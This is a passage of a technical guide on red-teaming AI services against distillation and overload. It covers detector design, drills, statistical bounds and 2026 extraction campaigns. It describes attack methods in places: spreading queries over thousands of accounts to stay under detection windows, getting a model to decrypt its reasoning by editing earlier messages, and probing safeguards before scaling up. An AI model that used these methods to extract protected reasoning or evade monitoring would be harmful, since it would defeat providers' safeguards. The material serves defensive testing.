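A provider can compare each account with similar customers or with its own history. Both methods help, but a new account has no history, and an extractor that passes for a company building test sets is judged by the lenient standard meant for such companies. With either method, the team should report false positives separately for chat users, coding tools and automated jobs. If 200 of the example service's 20,000 accounts run legitimate templated jobs and the detector flags them all, its overall false positive rate will be at least 1%, even if it flags no other legitimate account.

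### Linking related accounts

The attacker in the example scope spreads 50,000 requests over 30 days. A single account sending all of them would fill a 1,500-request window in about 22 hours. If the attacker splits them among 100 accounts, each account sends only 500 and never fills the window.

Monitoring the whole service doesn't solve this, because at 2,000 customer requests a minute the attack makes up only about 0.06% of traffic, and MMD already misses the attack in two windows out of five when its share is 5%. The provider has to find related accounts and pool their queries, so that the attack again makes up most of a window.

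To link accounts, the software first compares signals that two accounts may share. KultureGeek lists repeated requests, similar wording, payment methods and sending rhythm among the signs that reveal a campaign against Anthropic. The software treats each strong match as a connection, groups connected accounts and runs the window test on each group. Anthropic reports that one campaign was harder to recognise as coordinated because it used varied types of account, and that request metadata helped to attribute it.

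Chance matches are a serious problem because the example service's 20,000 accounts form about 200 million pairs. A signal that matches unrelated accounts once in a million pairs would create about 200 false links, and a few false links can join separate groups into one. Requiring two independent signals reduces false links but misses accounts that share only one. The team can test the linking by creating its extraction accounts in known groups, then counting how many of the true links the software finds and how many real customers it wrongly links to those accounts.

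### How many alarms are correct

Extraction is rare among customers, so even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. If $E$ accounts are extracting, $H$ are honest, the detector catches a share $d$ of extractors and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest accounts, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{dE}{dE + fH}$$

Suppose 20 of the example service's 20,000 accounts are extracting, and the detector catches 90% of them, or 18.

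| False positive rate | Honest accounts flagged | Extractors flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.2% | 2,837 | 18 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 200 | 18 | 8% |
| 0.3% | 60 | 18 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 18 | 47% |

The first and third rates come from the June tests of Mahalanobis distance and MMD, applied here as if each account were one window. Catching all 20 extractors at a 1% false positive rate would only raise the share of correct alarms from 8% to 9%, so a provider in this position gains more from reducing false positives than from catching the last two extractors.

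When 8% of alarms are correct, an automatic ban would cut off 200 honest customers to stop 18 extractors. A second check that confirms 90% of the extractors and only 5% of the honest accounts would leave about 16 extractors and 10 honest accounts, so 62% of the alarms would be correct. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful because an honest customer's templated job could trigger both.

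The table is also based on one decision per account. A detector that checks every account daily at a 0.1% false positive rate would flag about 3% of honest accounts, or 590, at least once in a month if its mistakes were independent from day to day. In practice, it would probably flag fewer accounts, but flag the same ones repeatedly.

### Running an unannounced drill

To find out whether anyone reads the alerts, the team has to run extraction while the monitoring staff are doing their normal work, because error rates don't measure this. Staff who expect a test watch more closely, so an announced drill shows at best how quickly they can react.

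1. The team sets the thresholds using past traffic from accounts it has good reason to trust, then measures false positives on later traffic that it held back. To support a claim of less than 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 harmless windows without one alarm.
2. It starts the simulated extraction in the fenced part of production, on a date the monitoring team doesn't know. The managers who authorised the exercise and the person who holds the private list of test accounts do know.
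3. It also runs a few harmless automated jobs of the same volume from other test accounts. If analysts ban these too, they are probably reacting to volume alone.
4. It records when the first query arrives, when the first alarm sounds, when a person looks at it, and when somebody stops the collection. It counts all false alarms over the same period, including those on real customers.
5. Afterwards, it tells the monitoring team, lifts any restriction that the drill caused for real customers, and deletes the test queries from the reference data.

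The last step matters because drill queries can contaminate the detector's reference data. If the reference holds a million recent queries, a drill of 50,000 makes up 5% of it, enough to have ruined the detector in the June experiment. The person with the private list also has to intervene before staff report a test account to the police, a payment company or another provider.

Time to detection means little without the number of answers the attacker collected in the meantime:

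$$\text{queries lost} = r\,(t_{\text{window}} + t_{\text{waiting}} + t_{\text{decision}})$$

Here $r$ is the rate of requests, and the three times are how long the window takes to fill, how long the alert waits for an analyst, and how long the analyst takes to act. Suppose an alert waits four hours and the analyst takes one hour to act. An account sending 60 requests a minute fills a window of 1,500 in 25 minutes and gets 19,500 answers, or 39% of the query budget, before anybody stops it. An account that spreads its requests over 30 days takes about 22 hours to fill the window and gets about 1,850 answers, less than 4% of the budget. Hiring analysts for the night shift would greatly reduce the number of answers the fast attacker gets, but a smaller window would do more against the slow attacker, since faster review would hardly help there.

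The custodian of the surrogate can then train a copy on only the answers collected before the staff acted. If that copy still meets the extraction criterion, the staff noticed the attack too late, even if their reported response time was short.

A handful of drills can't measure a detection rate precisely. A monitoring team that catches 85% of attacks in the long run would catch all ten attacks in a ten-drill test about one time in five.

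### Anthropic's results on live traffic

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) gives the fullest public figures on detection. The company cites what it calls early evidence of a 90 to 99% fall in the reasoning data that distillers harvest. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, according to The Straits Times.

Anthropic restricts how reasoning can move between accounts and blocks extraction attempts with a two-stage classifier whose reported false positive rate is below 0.1%, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic also bans persistent abusers, caps their usage and charges them for blocked queries. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage classifier for other kinds of misuse. A small probe reads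 the model's internal activations in all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which adds about 1% to the compute used. The distillation classifier may or may not work the same way.

Two detection stages can reach a low false positive rate even if neither does so alone. If the first flags 5% of harmless requests for the second to check, and the second wrongly blocks 2% of those, the combined rate is 0.1%. But the second stage also misses some of the extraction attempts that the first flags, so if each recognises 95% of the attempts it checks, together they stop about 90%.

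The classifier flags individual requests, not accounts, so its false positive rate doesn't belong in the table above. At 2,000 requests a minute, the example service handles 2.88 million a day, and a rate of 0.1% would block up to 2,880 harmless ones. Most of these would probably come from customers whose work resembles extraction, such as those who ask a model to explain its reasoning in detail.

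Anthropic's figures also rest on different kinds of evidence. The bans and blocked traffic occurred on its live service. The 90 to 99% figure is an estimate from live traffic, because the company must decide which accounts belong to distillers before it can count what they took. The false positive rate and the classifiers' strength come from its own evaluations. KultureGeek notes that no independent audit has confirmed the results.

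Extraction that the provider doesn't recognise is missing from its figures both before and after a new safeguard. Suppose distillers took 100 million reasoning tokens a day and the provider recognised 80 million of them. If new safeguards cut the recognised extraction to 4 million tokens and left the unrecognised extraction unchanged, the provider would see a fall of 95%, but the true fall would be 76%. Unannounced drills can help, because the provider knows exactly how much the planted accounts extracted and can measure the share that its monitoring missed.

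Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long the safeguards will withstand new techniques. The company has banned some accounts within two hours of a campaign's start, but in that time 100 accounts at the example service's limit of 60 requests a minute could collect 720,000 answers.

OpenAI's November 2026 post gave no false positive rate, as 日本時事新聞 noted, so customers can't compare the two companies' safeguards on this point.

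### What legitimate developers pay

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block before the model answers. Clubic explains that the charge is meant to make repeated extraction attempts more expensive, but that wrongly blocked customers also pay it. For them, the charge may be small. On the example service, a customer who sends a million typical requests a month and pays for the input tokens of 1,000 wrongly blocked ones would lose $1. The 1,000 unfinished tasks could cost the customer much more, especially if each was one step in a long job.

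A restriction that affects every conversation, whether or not a classifier flags it as suspicious, has other drawbacks. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that the service sends Claude's reasoning to the customer encrypted, and that the customer's software returns it with the next message. A user could get the model to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing what came before it. The service now checks that the earlier messages, tools and system prompt are unchanged, and returns an error if they aren't.

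Some legitimate programs also edit earlier messages: they summarise old parts of a long conversation to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through. Their developers can adapt the software or let the service drop the affected reasoning, but dropping it can significantly increase the number of output tokens. On several of the newer models, reasoning is also lost when somebody continues a session from an unlinked account, and the next answer may be slower and use more tokens.

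Anthropic limited the disruption by starting with accounts created on or after 31 August, where it saw the highest concentration of abuse. Older accounts can still edit conversations on models such as Claude Opus 5.5, but the check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. A provider planning a similar change can first replay its customers' real integrations on a test copy and measure how many return errors, how long developers need to repair them, and how many more tokens the others use.

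## Judging a result and repeating the test

If testers make 500 attempts to extract protected reasoning and all of them fail, then under certain assumptions the provider can set an upper bound on how often such attempts succeed, but it can't conclude that extraction is impossible.

### What zero successes can rule out

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (2010) finds it by taking logarithms:

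$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

If all 500 attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.6%. There could still be as many as 6,000 successes in a million attempts, or 96,000 in the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026. To lower the bound to one in a million, the team would need three million attempts without a success. The bound also assumes that the grader recognises every success. If it recognises only 80% of them, the bound rises to 0.75%.

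*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, when $n$ is above 30. For fewer attempts, the team should solve the first equation exactly. The example scope has ten resource exhaustion runs, and if all ten failed, the bound would be 26%.

### Why adaptive attempts weaken the bound

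An automated attacker's attempts are rarely independent. OpenAI's GPT-Red explores many versions of any attack it discovers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026). If a team runs 500 attempts using ten techniques, each worded 50 ways, it has closer to ten observations than 500 for judging whether another technique would work.

Attackers also learn from failed attempts, so their chance of success can rise during a test. For example, an attacker might fail 450 times while learning how an output filter works, then succeed in 5% of later attempts. A team that stopped at 450 would report an upper bound of 0.67% on the success rate. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studies a similar problem in fuzzing, where a tool feeds a program generated inputs to find errors. A tool that uses feedback to choose its next inputs becomes more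 likely to find a given error over time. Estimates designed for non-adaptive tools then understate the risk, and an engineer who trusts them may stop a search that should have run orders of magnitude longer.

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to resist prompt injection. Attacks written in advance almost never worked on these agents, but attackers that revised their text over about 250 attempts broke up to 10% of 40 tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) points out that the researchers had chosen tasks that simple attacks already broke on an unprotected model, so 10% is not an estimate for ordinary tasks.

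A team can still get a usable bound by treating a whole run as one observation. For each run, the team starts the attacker with no memory of earlier runs and allows it 500 attempts. Thirty such runs without a success put the upper bound on the chance that a run succeeds just under 10%. On the example service, the 15,000 requests would cost $33 if they were typical. The bound applies only to this attacker with this budget, and a better attacker could succeed more often.

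Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to estimate risks too rare for a small test to catch. They calculate each prompt's probability of producing the unwanted output, even when it is tiny. A provider can do this cheaply for a specific text, because it has its model's token probabilities. If $q(n)$ is the probability for the most successful of about $n$ prompts, they found that roughly

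$$-\ln q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

where the team fits the constants $c$ and $k$ to its most successful prompts. Say the best of 100 prompts works 0.1% of the time and the best of 1,000 works 1% of the time. The left side has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more falls of a third give 2.0, so the best of 100,000 prompts should work about 13% of the time. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later prompts resemble the tested ones, so it doesn't cover adaptive attackers either.

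### Plotting success against effort

An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use this arithmetic to criticise a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to break its safety rules. One scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 chances per request and the second had one. They then sent unmodified requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests.

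The team should therefore plot an effort curve, with the attacker's attempts or spending on the horizontal axis and the share of targets broken so far on the vertical axis. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated prompt injection, reports this share as ASR@k, the fraction of scenarios with at least one success in the first $k$ attempts.

An average over attack prompts can hide one prompt that always works, just as an average over attacker models can hide one model that always succeeds. In this invented comparison, a team tries 100 attack prompts on two services, and the table shows the expected share of prompts that have worked at least once.

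| Attempts with each prompt | Service A: every prompt works 1% of the time | Service B: one prompt always works, the others never do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 392 | 98% | 1% |

Collecting 10,000 reasoning traces is cheaper from service B than from service A, even though B looks safer on the curve. At the example service's typical price, collecting them from A takes about a million requests and costs $2,200. From B it takes 10,000 requests and costs $22, once the attacker has tried each prompt once to find the right one. The team should draw a separate curve for each technique and report the most successful single attack next to the average.

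If a curve is still rising when the budget runs out, an attacker with more money would probably do better. A flat curve is ambiguous, because the attacker may have run out of ideas. *AutoPI* separately measures coverage, the share of known techniques that produced at least one success. Coverage grows with the number of successes, so the study compares attackers at equal sample sizes.

Success rates also don't measure how much each success yields. A leaked sentence and a leaked trace of 20,000 tokens both count once, so an extraction curve should also show the number of tokens taken. Anthropic measured its October 2026 safeguards by the fall in data harvested. For resource exhaustion, the vertical axis can show other customers' waiting times or the provider's costs, with the spread as well as the average. In the over-generation benchmark by Manu and colleagues, the evolutionary search's outputs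 averaged well under twice the model's context window, but 25.2% of its attempts reached at least twice the window.

Grader error can also distort a comparison between an old safeguard and a new one. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail in half of all attacks, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. Because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. The red team therefore has to measure the grader's errors separately for each version of the safeguard.

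### A fix for one attack and a fix for its cause

Blocking every attack in the report may leave the underlying weakness in place. He et al. ran two automated attackers against the same small model, then trained a separate copy of that model on each attacker's successful attacks.

| Attacker | Practice tasks broken | Successful attacks collected | Worst result against unseen attacks after training |
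|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence here and in two of the other three settings that He and colleagues tried. They attribute this partly to repetition, since both attackers kept rewording a few strategies. The last column represents only 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and the grader that measured variety hasn't been compared with human judgement. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge a fix by the number of attacks it blocks.

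Reasoning extraction is a clearer example. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators never broke the company's encryption but manipulated models into reproducing the protected reasoning. Stronger encryption would not have stopped them, and a filter for their wording would have blocked only that wording. 日本時事新聞 reports that in GPT-6.2, OpenAI tied reasoning to the conversation it came from and prevented older, less protected models from reading newer models' reasoning. These changes should close that route however an attacker phrases the request.

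Even then, the provider may have misidentified the cause. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it leaks enough for an attacker to reconstruct approximate reasoning. A provider that has stopped exact traces from leaking should train a new surrogate on whatever still leaks, because the surrogate could be as good as before even without any exact traces.

To test whether a fix addresses the underlying cause, the team can withhold some of its successful techniques from the engineers. If the fix stops the disclosed techniques but not the withheld ones, it was probably too narrow.

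### A format for findings

A finding should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and decide what to do. This one describes an invented result from the example service.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | One customer can delay others by filling the KV cache |
| Conditions | Replica with the current model and serving software, a first-come, first-served queue, and background traffic occupying 240,000 of 400,000 cache tokens; one paid account |
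| Evidence | In 9 of 10 runs, at least 5% of other customers' requests waited more than 5 seconds, for 5 minutes in a row; the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 55% to nearly 100% |
| Attacker's cost | $4.80 per run, for 20 of the largest requests a minute over 10 minutes |
| Defender's loss | No direct loss, since serving the attack cost $2.40; refunds and lost customers are unknown |
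| Affected users | An average of 2,400 of the 20,000 requests from other customers per run; waits returned to normal 4 minutes after the attack |
| Cause | The limiter counts requests but not the memory they hold |
| Proposed change | Limit each organisation to 40,000 cache tokens across all its accounts |
| Retest | Repeat the 10 runs, then let the attacker change its method in 30 fresh runs; also time an honest customer's job of 100 long documents |

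The proposed change stops one organisation from filling the cache, but five organisations acting together could still fill it. The finding should record this remaining risk, or a manager may close the finding as solved.

### Ranking extraction against availability

Suppose the same exercise also produced the extraction result from the earlier worked example, in which the surrogate closed 55% of the gap in coding ability.

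| | Extraction finding | Queue finding |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's cost | $110 for answers and up to $2,000 for training | $4.80 |
| Time the attack takes | Up to 30 days | 10 minutes |
| What remains afterwards | The attacker keeps the surrogate | Normal service returns in 4 minutes |
| Chance that the provider notices | Uncertain | High |
| Main doubt | Free examples explain 15 of the 22 points gained | Only 10 runs |

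Before the exercise, the provider can define levels of urgency separately for each kind of harm, with a deadline for each level. For availability, the top level might cover any attack in which one account delays other customers' requests at a cost of less than $100. For extraction, it might cover a surrogate that meets the criterion and gets more than half of its improvement from the target model's answers. A single score for both harms would require deciding how many delayed requests equal one point of copied ability. That choice would be arbitrary, and changing it could reverse the ranking.

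By these rules, the provider would fix the queue immediately and give the extraction finding a later deadline. When two findings have the same deadline and need the same engineers, a manager has to choose which to address first and should write down why. Because the provider can't take back a surrogate model once someone has built it, the manager might reasonably start with a temporary restriction on extraction, even if the queue problem affects more people that week.

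The team should also check whether minor findings become serious when combined. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI initially thought the flaws couldn't be exploited. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. In the example service, token timings look harmless alone but could help an attacker fill the cache.

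### Retesting

日本時事新聞 reports that in November 2026 OpenAI advised other developers to keep records of successful attacks and repeat those attacks whenever they update their safeguards. Software engineers call such a collection a regression suite. It catches old weaknesses that return, for instance when a new serving package has its memory quota switched off.

Each attack needs several attempts. If an attack used to work 20% of the time, 14 failures in a row would be unlikely (4%) unless something had changed. But if a fix had only reduced the success rate to 5%, 14 failures in a row would still happen about half the time. A suite should also keep a few varied examples of each technique rather than thousands of rewordings, which would slow it down without testing much more.

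A suite can't find new methods because it contains only known attacks. Training a model on the same attacks also makes the suite less informative, as with GPT-Red, so the team should keep some attacks out of training. The team should also protect the whole collection because it lists methods that worked.

Several events should trigger a fresh exercise with an adaptive attacker:

- a new model, or a change in how long a model may reason
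- a feature, tool or partner platform that opens another route to the model
- different serving software, hardware or queue settings
- changes to prices, free credits or account limits
- a newly published attack, or an incident at another provider
- an unexplained change in live traffic
- six months without an exercise

The six months are a judgement, and a provider that releases models every few weeks will reach one of the other triggers sooner.

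### Choosing the testers

| Testers | Access | Incentives | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Design, logs and true reasoning traces | They know the system well, but their employer may prefer a reassuring result | The employer decides |
| Hired or invited | Whatever the agreement allows | Paid testers want to find something, and also want the next contract | The agreement decides |
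| Outside researchers | Usually what an ordinary customer has | A striking discovery brings them credit | They decide, usually after giving the provider time to respond |

In-house testers can make the most attempts, and they can find new types of attack. OpenAI's researchers told MIT Technology Review that GPT-Red found a type of prompt injection they had not seen before, in which the attacker inserts a false entry into another model's reasoning.

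Invited testers can have nearly as much access but less freedom to report what they find. In summer 2026, OpenAI gave researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research deep access to its internal systems, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and they had not verified OpenAI's fixes. Help Net Security suggests asking hired testers how many distinct techniques they covered and how the system held up against an attacker with hundreds of attempts. A vendor that reports only its number of successful attacks may have counted one technique thousands of times.

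Outside researchers can compare providers, which an in-house team normally can't. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, dated 10 August 2026, describes tests on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. The researchers reported the problem privately before publishing. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI confirmed the attacks were real, and that the researchers could no longer launch the same attacks after the providers acknowledged the report.

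A provider can have its own staff run the regression suite after every change and hire testers for new exercises. The testers' contract should let them publish the number of attempts, the success rates and whether they verified the fixes, even if the attack details stay confidential. Outside researchers need a private reporting channel and written permission to test, because terms of use like OpenAI's otherwise forbid much of their work.

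## What the exercises miss, judged against the campaigns of 2026

The extraction scope for the example service limits the attacker to one account, one provider and 30 days. Providers and three US security agencies accuse the companies that they say copied American models in 2026 of using thousands of accounts, moving between providers and continuing for months. The accusers are interested parties, but their claims are detailed enough to compare with what a team can reproduce in a test.

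### What providers and agencies reported

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release during its campaign. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from other firms.

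The numbers had grown by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
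| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

OpenAI's case was much smaller. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that low-level activity began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when about 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted an extraction pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but it published no technical evidence and doesn't know whether all the activity was connected. Google has also reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini model, according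 to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

The broadest accusation came on 8 September in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names six companies and dates the activity to at least late 2024. It describes requests sent through the providers' own interfaces, cloud hosts and unofficial resellers, with automatic rerouting when a provider blocks one route.

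The advisory can't be right that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, because those models came out in August and September 2025. The agencies also state that the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they present no direct evidence of state direction. The advisory is therefore more useful as a description of tactics, several of which Anthropic also reports, than as proof of which model trained on which answers.

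China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral and common technique and accused the United States of double standards, saying American companies have distilled Chinese models. The ministry also objected to security agencies intervening in ordinary commerce, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry credited the country's progress to its own technological strength, according to an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. In July, Moonshot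 had denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation, Tom's Hardware reports.

The Commerce Ministry's statement, as Xinhua reports it, doesn't mention false accounts or resellers. Those parts of the accusations matter most for testing because they determine what a provider can see.

| Reported behaviour | What an exercise can show | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 users send 16,000 requests in two days (OpenAI) | Whether the safeguards stop an extraction request | Whether anyone connects users who send about four requests each |
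| A campaign moves to a new model within 24 hours (Anthropic) | How well a surrogate copies one version of a model | Whether monitoring works on a new model's first day |
| Requests are spread over providers, cloud hosts and resellers (NSA, CISA and FBI) | How one provider's controls respond | The traffic that other companies receive |

### Thousands of accounts and other people's requests

At four requests per user, no user in OpenAI's case would have filled even one of the 50-query batches in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues. The provider has to link the users before it can run a batch-based detector on their queries. A team can create 4,000 test accounts on its own service, but it has to invent their addresses, payment details and histories, and the test result depends on how realistic those are. It would be better to copy the patterns from accounts the provider has already banned.

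Research tests are also smaller than the 2026 campaigns. In an image experiment, Diao and colleagues spread the queries over 50 accounts, about a hundredth of the number in Moonshot's network. Their defence makes answers overlap across accounts, so it should work best against campaigns that use very many accounts.

Resellers make it harder to tell what an account is being used for. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction with unrelated customers' requests. Those customers include university professors and students, according to Risky Business' *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Linking the accounts would identify the reseller, but not which of its customers was training a model. To reproduce some of this in a drill, the team can mix its extraction queries with realistic chat traffic on every test account, then check whether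 analysts can tell the two apart.

Attackers may not even need to mix extraction queries with ordinary ones. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. All the prompts in such a campaign come from real customers. The MMD detector missed every batch when most of the queries were real chat requests, so a provider would have to rely on account and network signals.

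SenseTime's training data included conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors, according to the same report. A company that buys conversations sends no queries for them, so rate limits, quotas and detectors aimed at the buyer cannot detect or limit the purchase. The team can still estimate how useful such conversations are by training one surrogate on the target model's answers to ordinary prompts from a public chat collection and another on its answers to prompts chosen for extraction, then comparing the two.

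### Months of activity

Alibaba's campaign against Claude ran for at least parts of three months, and the agencies date DeepSeek's activity to 2024. A 30-day test of one model version misses two advantages of a long campaign.

One situation the exercises miss is an attacker who is already present when a new model is released. A provider may need days of ordinary traffic to set a detector's threshold for that model, but MiniMax switched to a new model within one day of its release. The team can test this by starting a drill on release day.

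Extraction queries may also already be in the data that the provider treats as normal. In the experiment by Liu, Guo and Dong, even a small share of them weakened detection. Exercises don't reproduce this effect because the red team deletes its queries afterwards. The team could leave some in a copy of the reference data and measure how much detection weakens.

### Other providers and partner-hosted copies

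An attacker who can choose between routes will use the weakest, which may be a copy of the model on a partner's platform. Suppose 0.2% of attempts to extract reasoning succeed against the example service, and 54% succeed against a partner's older copy. The attacker would then pay $41 for 10,000 traces instead of the $11,000 estimated from the provider's own test.

The provider needs the partner's consent to extend the test to the partner's platform. It could make an annual test part of the hosting contract and wait to publish a model's success rate until it has results from every route.

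Campaigns that target several competing providers are harder to test for and detect. The agencies accuse Moonshot of using versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok to train its models. A provider testing alone would train a surrogate only on its own model's answers, while an attacker could combine answers from all four. Each provider also sees only part of the traffic, so a campaign that would be obvious in the combined traffic may look small to each of them.

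Sharing information could help providers a great deal. If four providers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing their part of a campaign, there is a 94% chance that at least one will notice. The others benefit only if they receive a warning they can use. The advisory recommends such sharing, but SecureWorld notes that the advisory doesn't specify who should organise it or what legal protection the companies would have. OpenAI shared its findings with the Frontier Model Forum and through government channels. Providers could test the arrangement by planting related accounts at several companies and timing how long a warning takes to reach the last company.

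### Attackers who test the defences

Attackers run their own exercises. Anthropic describes a company that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, and the company then ran a larger campaign with the techniques that worked. On the example service, 12,000 typical requests would cost $26. If 0.2% had succeeded, the company would have had 24 working techniques.

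An average success rate is therefore a poor measure of the second stage of such a campaign. A red team can model both stages by letting its attacker try many techniques, then collect answers with the best ones until someone stops it. The result to report is the number of useful answers collected in the second stage.

The agencies also recommend altering answers for suspected extractors without telling them. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists options including less detailed reasoning, inconsistent style and a switch to a less capable model. But according to NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies already check the quality of the answers they receive to detect such countermeasures.

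If a provider alters its answers enough to spoil them as training data, it is also likely to lower their quality noticeably. If the share of correct answers falls from 80% to 60%, for example, an attacker could normally detect the change with about a hundred questions whose answers it already knows. A subtler alteration might go unnoticed but do little harm to the surrogate model trained on the answers. The simulated attacker should therefore check the answers it receives, discard those it distrusts and move to another account or route, because training the surrogate on every altered answer would make the defence look better than it is.

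Silent alteration can also distort the exercise. If the provider's systems flag a test account and give it worse answers, the team may conclude that the model is hard to copy. Someone with access to the internal logs has to confirm what each account received. The agencies say that safety researchers and outside evaluators should be told about such changes, but honest heavy users have no such assurance. SecureWorld expects some of them to wonder whether they are getting degraded answers.

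### Weaknesses between features

Panfilov and colleagues found reasoning leaks at several providers. These leaks matter for test design because every component involved could have passed its own test.

Red teams can test whether an outsider can read encrypted data without the key, and whether the model refuses a direct request for its reasoning. Passing both tests doesn't show that readable reasoning never leaves the service, because it could still leak when a customer uses several features together. OpenAI's encryption held during the July campaign, but the reasoning was still at risk.

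Such a gap can also go unnoticed when a company divides work among teams. One team may assume that only the original model will receive a piece of data, while another team adds a feature that passes the data elsewhere. Each team tests its own feature against its own specification, and neither specification states the assumption. A fix can have the same limit, as with the leak that OpenAI's first repairs missed.

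The remedy is a rule that covers the whole service, like the statements about spending limits: no permitted sequence of requests, by any route, returns withheld reasoning in readable form. A program can then search for combinations that break the rule. Suppose the example service has ten features, three model versions and four routes, which can be used in any combination. That makes 120 configurations and 14,280 ordered pairs of different ones. At 100 attempts per pair, the search needs 1.4 million requests, which cost about $3,100 at the typical price.

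Testing every sequence of three different configurations would take about 169 million requests and cost $370,000, so the team has to choose among them. It can prioritise sequences in which one feature uses data that another produced, and any sequence that crosses from one account, model or host to another. The search also needs a grader that recognises reworded reasoning, and it finds only techniques that its attacker can produce. Outside researchers therefore remain valuable, because they may not share the assumptions of the people who designed the features.

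### Overload and runaway bills

Overload is harder to judge because strain on a service looks similar whatever caused it. In January 2025, DeepSeek restricted new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. Its app had just reached the top of Apple's US download chart, so new users could have caused much of the strain, and the notice included no traffic figures to distinguish them from an attack. In March 2025, ordinary demand for image generation in ChatGPT exceeded what OpenAI's chips could handle, and the company temporarily limited the feature.

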